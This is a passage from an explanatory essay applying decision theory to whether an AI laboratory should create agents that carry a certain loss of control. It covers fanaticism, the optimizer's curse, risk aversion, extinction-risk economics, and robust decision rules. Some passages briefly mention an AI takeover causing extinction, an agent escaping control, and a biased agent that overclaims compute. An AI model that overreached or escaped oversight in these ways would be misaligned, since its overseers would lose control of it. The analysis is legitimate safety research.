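Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the two ends, except to break ties. This deals with Pruss's game, but it makes the exact position of the threshold far too important. A chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

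Kosonen has also shown that others can exploit people who ignore small probabilities. Suppose a principal ignores any chance below 0.01%, and a gamble costs 1 and has a 0.015% chance of paying a million. The principal counts that chance and values the gamble at 149. Now suppose the principal will take the gamble only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the chance of winning is 0.0075%, which the principal ignores. It counts only the 50% chance of losing 1, so it would pay 0.4 to cancel the arrangement. If the coin then lands heads, it would pay 100 to get back the gamble it paid to cancel.

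The same inconsistency can make a principal careless about harm. Suppose a laboratory with this threshold creates 200 agents, each with an independent 0.005% chance of causing a large loss. The laboratory ignores the danger if it considers the agents one at a time, but not if it considers them together, because the chance of at least one large loss is then about 1%.

Wilkinson's more general argument applies to anyone who rejects fanaticism, whatever their reason. Suppose a principal does not think that a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit is better than a certain benefit of 1. The total value of the world also includes things the principal can't affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If the principal is uncertain enough about that, and its uncertainty has the right shape, then the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the world's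 total value above any given level, and more likely for some levels. Decision theorists call this advantage stochastic dominance, and it is hard to deny that an option that has it is better. But if the principal therefore prefers the long shot, it also knows that it would lose this preference if it learned exactly how well those people lived, whatever the answer was.

Wilkinson uses a probability distribution with tails so heavy that it has no average, and one may doubt that anybody's uncertainty about ancient history is like that. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) raises the deeper objection that the principles behind this argument and the one about distant galaxies, in their general form, are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, so a fanatic can use only restricted versions of them. Wilkinson defends the premises of a closely related argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

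Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value must prefer it to any prize it could yield. They would also trade whatever they won from one such gamble for a chance to play another. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatic faces some version of this problem. Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position, described in a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. It allows a person's preferences to be incomplete, so that neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be better. On this view, a laboratory could reasonably either create the agent or decline to, which is probably the most these arguments can establish.

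### Doubting the estimate

These arguments all take the probabilities as given, but a principal can accept fanaticism and still refuse the mugger because it doesn't believe the figures. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. If the chance falls by three quarters each time the promised benefit doubles, each doubling halves the expected benefit.

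Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a related argument for sometimes treating very small probabilities as zero, because the evidence is seldom precise enough to determine them. Unlike Monton's proposal, this argument would not justify ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance in a lottery with known odds. It does apply to an automated researcher, for which estimates of one in a million and one in a billion may be equally easy to defend.

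The option with the highest estimate also turns out worse than predicted, on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because a high estimate is more likely to include an error in the option's favor. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option is really worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will seem about 0.85 better than it is, and the best-looking of 30 about 2 better. A laboratory that compared 30 worthless agents, using estimates with errors twice that size, would therefore expect the best-looking one to be worth about 4, the same as version A.

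The problem is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler calculated in a 2007 correction to their paper that if three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the revised estimate is

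prior average + w × (estimate − prior average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose τ is 3 and agents are worth −1 on average, since most bring only the certain loss.

| Proposed agent | Estimated value | Error, s | Weight, w | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches training runs | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
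| Automated researcher | 19 | 9 | 0.1 | +1.0 |
| Automated researcher, with a grander forecast | 190 | 90 | 0.001 | −0.8 |

The automated researcher looks almost five times as valuable as the agent that watches training runs before the revision, but is worth less after it. If the forecast and its error were both ten times larger, the revised value would fall below zero. The mugger would therefore fail to persuade a principal that reasoned this way by adding zeros.

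The result depends heavily on the prior. *SAGE* (2026), a method in which an AI agent searches for better prompts, estimates the prior from the measured effects of all the candidates. A laboratory could do the same for agents that watch training runs, but not yet for automated researchers. A bell-curve prior makes enormous benefits practically impossible. If a few inventions are worth millions of times as much as a typical one, the prior should allow for that, and the correction would then lower a high estimate by less. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker cares more about valuing the chosen option accurately or about not choosing the wrong one.

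Correcting the estimates does not refute fanaticism, because a small chance of an enormous benefit may remain, and the principal would still have to decide how much it should count. But few proposals to build an agent come with evidence good enough to support such a chance after the correction, so a laboratory will usually do better to question the forecast than to look for an upper limit on value.

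### Speculative harms from the same agent

A principal that counts speculative benefits should also count speculative harms. Russell defines fanaticism to cover both, so for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some greater disaster is even worse. If an agent has a chance p of bringing a benefit V and a chance h of causing a harm H, creating it is worth pV − hH − 1.

The benefit and the harm cancel when pV equals hH. The agent is then worth −1, so the principal should refuse. Pascal could give the mugger the same reply, since a being with magical powers might just as well punish him for handing over the wallet, or reward him for keeping it. But the reply works only if the chances of these outcomes balance almost perfectly. When 1,000 quadrillion happy days are at stake, a difference in probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion is worth one day, which is the value of the wallet. The mugger's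 promise is very poor evidence, but it might be enough to make that difference.

With an AI agent, there are better reasons to expect p and h to differ, since better alignment raises p and lowers h. Suppose V and H are both a million, and p and h are both 0.01%. The expected benefit and the expected harm are then 100 each, so creating the agent is worth −1 because of the certain loss of control. If a reliable means of stopping the agent halved h and reduced p by only a tenth, the agent would be worth 90 − 50 − 1 = 39. If h were instead twice p, it would be worth 100 − 200 − 1 = −101. In both cases the certain loss hardly matters, and the decision depends on the ratio of p to h, which are both guesses.

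The principal can also upset the balance by treating large benefits and large harms differently. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less. If the principal capped benefits at 10,000 but left harms uncapped, the agent with equal chances of large benefit and large harm would be worth 1 − 100 − 1 = −100. The principal would then refuse any agent with a small chance of a large enough disaster, unless refusing carried a similar danger, for instance because the agent might have prevented a different disaster.

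Ignoring probabilities below a threshold protects a laboratory from extravagant promises, but it can also make the laboratory ignore serious warnings. Suppose the large loss in version B is a million instead of 1,000, and q is 0.05%. A laboratory that ignores any chance below 0.1% values the agent at 4, when its expected value is 4 − 500 = −496.

The optimizer's curse affects estimates of harm too. A laboratory that picks the proposal with the highest net estimate will tend to pick one whose benefits it has overestimated and whose dangers it has underestimated. It should therefore look hardest for missed dangers in the proposal it ranks highest.

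## Risk aversion

A principal can believe its estimates and still refuse an agent with a positive expected value, such as the one in version A, because the principal will probably end up worse off. Decision theorists give two explanations for why this can be reasonable. In the first, each extra unit of good matters less than the one before. In the second, the principal gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, even if every unit of good matters equally.

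### When each extra unit matters less

Suppose a principal starts with a stock w of whatever it values, and each possible payoff xᵢ has a probability pᵢ. It then chooses the option with the highest

expected utility = Σ pᵢ × u(w + xᵢ),

where the utility function u is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as the total rises. A common choice for u is the natural logarithm, with which every doubling of the total adds the same amount of utility.

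With a stock of 10, creating the agent in version A gives an expected utility of 0.05 × ln 109 + 0.95 × ln 9 = 2.322, and refusing gives ln 10 = 2.303, so the principal creates the agent. With a stock of 5, creating it gives 0.05 × ln 104 + 0.95 × ln 4 = 1.549, and refusing gives ln 5 = 1.609, so the principal refuses, because it would probably lose a fifth of its stock. The principal creates the agent only if its stock is above about 7.8.

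The large loss in version B would wipe out any principal with a stock of 1,001 or less. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as the total approaches zero, so such a principal must refuse for any q above zero. When q is 0.1%, a principal with a stock of 1,010 also refuses, but one with 2,000 values the agent at about 2.5, not far below its expected value of 3.

Economists often use a family of utility functions, u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), in which a higher γ means more curvature and so more risk aversion. The logarithm is the case where γ is 1. If γ is 2, a principal needs a stock of about 25 before it will create the agent in version A.

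### Extra weight for worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that two people can value every outcome alike, agree on the probabilities, and still reasonably disagree about a gamble. Her theory, which Buchak (2017) summarises in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, therefore adds a person's attitude to risk as a third ingredient. It ranks the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and treats a gamble as the worst outcome plus a series of possible improvements:

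risk-weighted expected utility = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n.

Here Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, and r is a function that turns this chance into a weight. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², unlikely improvements get weights much smaller than their probabilities.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so it is slightly better than the job. If the probability of getting at least each higher utility is squared, the start-up is worth only 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10, and the job is much better.

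Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as taking the gamble twice and keeping the worse result. If utility equals the payoff, version A is then worth −1 + 0.05² × 100 = −0.75, so the principal refuses. Version B with q at 0.1% is worth −1,001 + 0.999² × 1,000 + 0.05² × 100, or about −2.75, although its expected value is +3.

Most of the change in version B comes from the benefit.

| Part of version B, q = 0.1% | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with squared probabilities |
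|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of control | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of the large loss | −1 | −2.00 |
| Chance of the benefit | +5 | +0.25 |
| Total | +3 | −2.75 |

Squaring only doubles the weight of a very unlikely disaster, but it cuts the weight of a 5% chance of success to a twentieth of its original value. A principal that adopted this rule mainly from fear of disaster would therefore find that its main effect was to discount long shots. The result also depends on how risk-averse the principal is. With the milder r(P) = P^1.5, version A is worth about +0.12, and the principal creates the agent.

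The two accounts give different results when the principal is rich. With logarithmic utility and a stock of 10,000, version A is worth 3.98, almost exactly its expected value. A principal that squares probabilities and values every unit equally still refuses it, however large its stock. A principal can also combine the accounts by using a concave u in Buchak's formula, which makes it more cautious than either account alone would.

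### How much curvature matters

Economists have used concave utility to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth that advanced AI might bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) found that the answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with about a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

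The willingness to gamble under logarithmic utility also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best policy is not to use the AI at all. In the model, using AI for longer is worthwhile only while the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The ratio is 10 at a risk of 1%, but only 5 at 2%.

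In a second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Curvature, γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
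| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. If death has a utility of 0 and today's consumption is 1, the utility function that matches Jones's value of life is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. A gamble between extinction and the ceiling would be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below 1 in 7, or 14.3%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which in this model halves the figure to 7.1%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

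Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious figures. They imagine an AI that takes over humanity's main economic decisions and either causes extinction immediately or raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 40% a year. With curvature of 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity would accept a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage in the paper prints this as 0.0028%, mistaking the probability, 0.0028, for a percentage.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the same planner would want at least 196 years between the takeover and extinction.

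This figure depends as much on an assumption about how good life is now as on the curvature. The results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. When γ is 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years. The last column below combines Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates with Jones's value of life.

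| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | The same with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Risk aversion makes a large difference in both columns, but only the first column supports the conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable. Jones's value of life is better founded because it comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Neither paper provides much basis for choosing the right curvature. Economists estimate it from people's ordinary choices about money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that it may not describe humanity's attitude to extinction.

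A planner who would accept a risk might still pay a great deal to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with logarithmic utility who faces a 10% chance of immediate extinction would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove it, yet would create the AI at a risk as high as 45%. A laboratory with good reason to proceed can therefore still be spending far too little on safety.

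### When refusing is dangerous too

Risk aversion favours refusal in these examples because refusing is safe. If the status quo is dangerous, a cautious principal may have more reason to create the agent than a risk-neutral one. Suppose an agent's only benefit is removing a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and handing over control is a certain loss of 1.5. The expected loss from the danger is 1, so a principal that follows expected value refuses. A cautious principal that squares the 99.9% chance of avoiding the loss counts the danger as about 2 and creates the agent, much as cautious people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

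The last column of Jones's table shows the same effect on a larger scale. If AI also halved mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk of extinction when γ is 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives have this effect because the ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. People already die under the status quo, which is also central to Bostrom's model of when to launch advanced AI.

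Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI makes everyone live longer, because future people would benefit too. In Jones's simplest example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting the future would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

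The argument depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Jones acknowledges that many people would want a lower limit on the acceptable risk for that reason. Growiec and Prettner agree that an AI that protected humanity from other causes of extinction would be more attractive, but they consider those dangers small compared with the risk from a misaligned AI, and point out that AI could make some of them worse, for example by designing pathogens. The case for acting is therefore strongest when the agent would reduce a large, familiar harm such as disease.

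### One's own impact and the state of the world

A principal that wants to be cautious has to decide what to be cautious about. Hilary Greaves and colleagues define risk aversion "with respect to some quantity X" (quoted in Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*). A laboratory that wants to do good could be risk averse about the difference it makes or about how well the world goes as a whole.

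These can lead to opposite choices. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious cyberattack, and the world will be worth 0 if it happens and 100 if it does not. A laboratory can create either a research agent that adds 10 in both cases, or a defensive agent that adds 18 if the attack happens and nothing otherwise.

| Agent | World if attacked | World if not attacked | Laboratory's impact, squared probabilities | World's value, squared probabilities |
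|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 110 | 10 | 35 |
| Defensive | 18 | 100 | 4.5 | 38.5 |

A laboratory that is cautious about its own impact chooses the research agent, because the defensive agent will probably be useless half the time. A laboratory that is cautious about the state of the world chooses the defensive agent, because it helps when help is needed most.

Aversion to having no impact is hard to defend when other people's welfare is at stake, since it does not matter to them which laboratory helped. Without that aversion, the first account gives much less reason to refuse agents like the one in version A. If the stock is everything of value in the world, most projects are small in comparison, and concave utility gives almost the same answer as expected value. A chance of extinction is different because it puts the whole stock at risk. A laboratory that cares about the world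 should therefore accept many projects that will probably fail, but be very cautious about the few that could do enormous damage.

### The independence axiom

Concave utility is compatible with the consistency conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to justify expected utility, but Buchak's theory violates one of them. The independence axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both cases. The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people break this rule:

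- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the choices differ only in that both options in the first include an additional 89% chance of $1 million. Expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever utilities we assign to the sums of money, but squared probabilities can. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the options in the first pair are worth 1 and 0.990, and those in the second are worth 0.012 and 0.020.

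The textbook chapter *Risk* sets out an argument by defenders of the axiom that people who break the axiom will make plainly bad choices when a decision has several stages. Suppose someone squares probabilities and values $5 million twice as much as $1 million. They have an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. Otherwise, they must choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, they would plan not to gamble, because that guarantees them $1 million. But if they reach the choice, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, compared with 1 for the million, so they gamble. Their later choice conflicts with their plan, even though they had already allowed for everything they have since learned.

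Buchak (2012) replies in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that the axiom rules out a reasonable concern, because expected utility does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. The certain million has a much higher minimum than the gamble it is paired with, but both options in the second pair can leave a person with nothing, so it makes sense to try for the larger prize there. The value of one part of a gamble can therefore depend on the other parts. Buchak also proves that people whose preferences meet a weaker set of conditions choose as if maximising risk-weighted expected utility, and concludes that no argument shows expected utility to be the only rational rule.

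Some evidence suggests that people find this reasoning persuasive. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites a 1968 experiment in which 40% of participants made Allais's choices, but 80% judged the reasoning for them more logical than the alternative. In a second experiment, which described the options differently, the figure was 50%. The philosopher James Joyce thinks many people make these choices for a worse reason, because they treat the certain million as already theirs and exaggerate the pain of losing it. Buchak accepts that some do. The defence needs only to show that somebody could have these preferences for good reasons. It does show this, but it does not remove the conflict between plans and later choices.

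The theory is also hard to apply in practice. The benefit of 100 in version A might really be an equal chance of 0 or 200. This leaves the expected value unchanged, but with squared probabilities the value of version A falls from −0.75 to −0.875. A principal that uses Buchak's theory therefore has to describe each outcome in full before calculating, which is difficult for something like an automated researcher.

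*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises the different problem that someone with no preference between two options may still object to a coin toss between them. If probabilities are squared, a certain 1 and a 50% chance of 4 are both worth 1, but a coin toss between them is worth only 0.75. The paper's preferred alternative applies the extra weights to the outcomes themselves, so a person can be nearly neutral about small risks and much more cautious about large ones.

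The theory's case for refusing ordinary agents is weaker when a principal creates many of them. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that a rational person should consider a whole course of action, and that risk-weighting then gives approximately the same advice as expected utility. With squared probabilities, a thousand independent agents like the one in version A are together worth about 3,600, but a principal that considered them one at a time would refuse them all. It should consider them together, as the laboratory that ignored small chances of harm should have done. Buchak's kind of caution is easier to justify for an automated researcher that a laboratory creates only once.

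### Whose attitude to risk should count

Neither account covers how cautious a principal should be on someone else's behalf. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that there is no correct attitude to risk, so an AI system's should match that of the person making the decision. In one example, an AI system advised a woman to have a surgical test for cancer after a negative biopsy. She declined because she was less risk-averse than the system and knew more about her own health. In that case, the person deciding would also bear most of the consequences.

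Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways to design an AI agent that acts for a user. A proxy agent copies the user's own attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk, and users choose from a range of tools, much as employees choose between cautious and aggressive retirement funds. A proxy suits people who care about both the results and how others take risks for them. For example, someone might feel wronged if their financial adviser gambled their savings without permission, even if the gamble succeeded.

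The report favours off-the-shelf tools, partly because it is hard to measure how much risk a person wants to take. In the experiments it reviews, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, but different methods gave inconsistent results, and people's answers to hypothetical questions did not reliably predict what they would do. Matching the user's attitude to risk is a good rule for a restaurant booking, but developers might have to overrule some users when strangers could be hurt. For example, a passenger who hates being late might want a driverless car to exceed the speed limit by 30 miles an hour, which would endanger other people on the road.

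A laboratory that creates a powerful agent puts far more people at risk than a reckless passenger does. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company heads, who may be unusually willing to take risks, will make the choice for everyone. The laboratory's own willingness to take risks should have little influence on such a decision, for the same reason that its staff's enjoyment of being in charge should not.

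Buchak proposes that when we decide for other people without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing them, but does not need permission to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already assumes that exposing people to losses is worse than depriving them of gains. An overly cautious financial adviser also harms a client, who ends up with less money than they could have had.

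Both points apply to an AI laboratory. If it refuses to create an automated researcher, people who would have been cured by a treatment the researcher discovered have a complaint. If it does create one, people who did not agree to a risk of catastrophe seem to have a stronger complaint. Buchak's rule also depends heavily on how "within reason" is interpreted, because a laboratory that deferred to the most cautious person alive would never create anything.

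People would disagree even if they all had the same utility function. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse it and the poorer person should accept. But the poorer person should accept only if they would receive a share of the growth, and a laboratory usually can't promise that.

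## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Logarithmic utility and Buchak's theory both require a value for q, the chance of the large loss in version B, and nobody has the evidence to estimate it for something like an automated researcher. A principal without that estimate can use a rule that requires only a list of the possible outcomes, or one that requires only a range for each probability. People often call such rules robust because they don't rely on a single estimate that may be wrong. But different robust rules can give opposite answers, even about version A.

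### The worst outcome and the largest regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald thought it reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or are unknown. The worst outcome of creating the agent is −1 in version A and −1,001 in version B. Refusing is worth 0, so a principal that follows maximin refuses both, however large the possible benefit. Because the loss of control is certain, the principal refuses every agent that might bring no benefit, provided that refusing is safe.

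The rule may lead the principal to refuse the agent even when refusing is dangerous. In the earlier example, the principal accepts a 1.5 loss of control for protection against a loss of 1,000. If the agent might fail, the worst outcome of creating it is −1,001.5, because the principal gives up control and the loss happens anyway. The worst outcome of refusing is −1,000, so the principal refuses. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object that a disaster in which every option does badly can determine the decision, even if the choice makes almost no difference to that disaster.

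Leonard Savage, who also gave one of the main justifications for expected utility, proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines an option's regret as how far it falls short of the best available option, given how the world turns out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

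| What the agent would do | Regret from creating it | Regret from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the benefit | 0 | 99 |
| Bring neither the benefit nor the large loss | 1 | 0 |
| Cause the large loss (version B only) | 1,001 | 0 |

In version A, the largest regret is 1 from creating the agent and 99 from refusing, so the principal creates it. In version B, the largest regret is 1,001 from creating the agent and 99 from refusing, so the principal refuses, whether q is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The principal would also create the agent that might remove a danger, because the largest regret is 1.5 from creating it and 998.5 from refusing.

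Minimax regret does not protect against extravagant promises. If the possible benefit in version B were above 1,002, the principal would create the agent however unlikely the benefit was. Bostrom's mugger would succeed even more easily. If he promised more than two happy days for a wallet worth one, Pascal would hand it over, because his greatest possible regret would be larger from keeping it than from losing it. Under maximin, Pascal would keep the wallet whatever the mugger promised.

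The answer can change if the principal can delegate only part of the work. Manski shows that minimax regret then favours partial delegation, so that neither kind of mistake is too large. Suppose a laboratory could give an agent any share of its jobs, and all the gains and losses grew in proportion. It would hand over 99 / (99 + 1,001) = 9% of the jobs in version B and 99% in version A. Proportionality is a reasonable assumption for restarting jobs, but an agent given 9% of the jobs could do more than 9% of the damage if it escaped control.

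### The difference from risk aversion

Anderson and Zachary point out that maximin is the limit of increasing risk aversion. Suppose the utility of a payoff z is 1 − e^(−kz), where a higher k means more risk aversion. If k is 0.02, a principal creates the agent in version A but refuses in version B even if q is one in a billion, because the utility of losing 1,001 is so low. This principal would create the agent in version B if q were one in 100 billion, so its choice depends on q, whereas a principal that follows maximin doesn't need to know q.

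A principal that follows minimax regret accepts version A, because the rule gives equal weight to a missed benefit and a loss of the same size. A principal that squares probabilities refuses it, so minimax regret is not a form of risk aversion in this sense.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows that people can dislike unknown probabilities for reasons unrelated to risk aversion. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black, while urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. They tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A.

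No single probability for urn B can explain this. If someone thought black had less than a 50% chance there, red would have more than 50%, and they should prefer a bet on red from urn B to any bet on urn A. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so even the most cautious person just wants the best chance of winning.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by proposing that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility within that range. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, then so could the chance of red. At worst, either bet on urn B has an expected value of $30, compared with $50 for urn A. When utility is proportional to the payoff, this rule means choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value.

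They also prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses this way. One condition is that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back in urn B has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is therefore worth $50, although either bet alone is worth only $30.

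Using worst-case expected value is different from making one pessimistic estimate. Suppose two research agents would each cause a loss of control worth 30. One will bring a benefit of 100 if a scientific theory is true, and the other will bring the same benefit if it is false. The chance that the theory is true is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Either agent alone is worth −10 in the worst case, but creating both brings a certain benefit of 100 for a loss of 60, a net gain of 40. The principal should refuse either agent if offered alone but create both if offered together.

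Ellsberg's pattern is less universal than this may suggest. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. But they also found more room for alternative theories when the probabilities were unknown, and large differences between individuals.

### Four answers about the same agent

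Suppose a principal thinks the chance of the benefit in version A is between 0.5% and 10%. The expected value of creating the agent is then between −0.5 and +9. The worst case is below 0, so a principal that follows the worst-case rule would not create the agent. It would do so if it could rule out chances of 1% or less.

A principal can also apply minimax regret to expected values. Creating the agent would fall short of refusing by at most 0.5, while refusing could fall short of creating it by as much as 9, so the principal creates it. The table adds version B, with q between 0.1% and 1%. Each cell lists the figure for creating the agent first.

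| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse (−1 against 0) | Refuse (−1,001 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | Create (1 against 99) | Refuse (1,001 against 99) |
| Worst-case expected value | Refuse (−0.5 against 0) | Refuse (−10.5 against 0) |
| Minimax regret over expected values | Create (0.5 against 9) | Refuse (10.5 against 8) |

A laboratory that calls its decision robust has therefore told us little unless it names the rule it used. In version A, minimax regret seems more sensible, since refusing would risk losing 9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. In version B, all four rules lead to refusal, but only the two that use ranges respond to evidence about probabilities. For example, a principal that showed q to be no higher than 0.7% would create the agent under the last rule, because its largest shortfall from doing so would be 7.5 instead of 10.5.

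With worst-case expected value, the principal decides how much to rely on its estimates by choosing the width of the range of probabilities. The rule is the same as expected value if the range is a single number, and the same as maximin if the range includes every possible probability.

### Delegation without a prior

In the model of an agent that always wants too much computing time, the principal considered every job length from 0 to 1,000 hours equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The principal knows the shortest and longest times a job could need but has no idea how common each length is. It judges a way of delegating by the largest loss that any job could cause. The loss is still the square of the error, with time in thousands of hours. A perfectly informed principal would lose nothing, so regret equals loss, and maximin and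 minimax regret give the same answer.

If the principal sets the time itself, it should choose 500 hours. Its worst loss is then 0.5² = 0.25, which occurs if the job needs no time or 1,000 hours. If it delegates to an agent with a bias of b, its worst loss is b². It should therefore delegate if b is at most 0.5 and set the time itself if b is larger.

A cap reduces the average loss but not the worst loss. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 800 hours, the agent still takes 200 hours too many on any job that needs less than 600, so the worst loss remains 0.04. He and colleagues prove that no other fixed limit does better, because an agent with any useful freedom can get exactly what it wants on some job.

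The threshold of 0.5 is well above the 0.29 that applied to uncapped delegation when all job lengths were equally likely. It is higher because guessing is three times as bad in the worst case as it is on average (1/4 compared with 1/12), while an agent that always takes b too much is equally bad in both cases. Distrusting the probabilities therefore makes the principal less cautious about the agent. At a bias of 0.4, for example, a principal that trusts the uniform prior sets the time itself, while one that trusts no prior lets the agent set it, even though the agent will waste 400 hours on most jobs. This difference depends on ruling out caps, since with the best cap the threshold under the uniform prior is also 0.5.

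The principal can do better by partly randomizing how much freedom the agent gets. In an example from He et al., the bias is 0.5 and any fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. The principal instead allots 250 hours with a probability of one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 500 to 1,000 hours.

| Hours the job needs | Loss if the principal allots 250 | Loss if the agent chooses | Average loss |
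|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 500 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1,000 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

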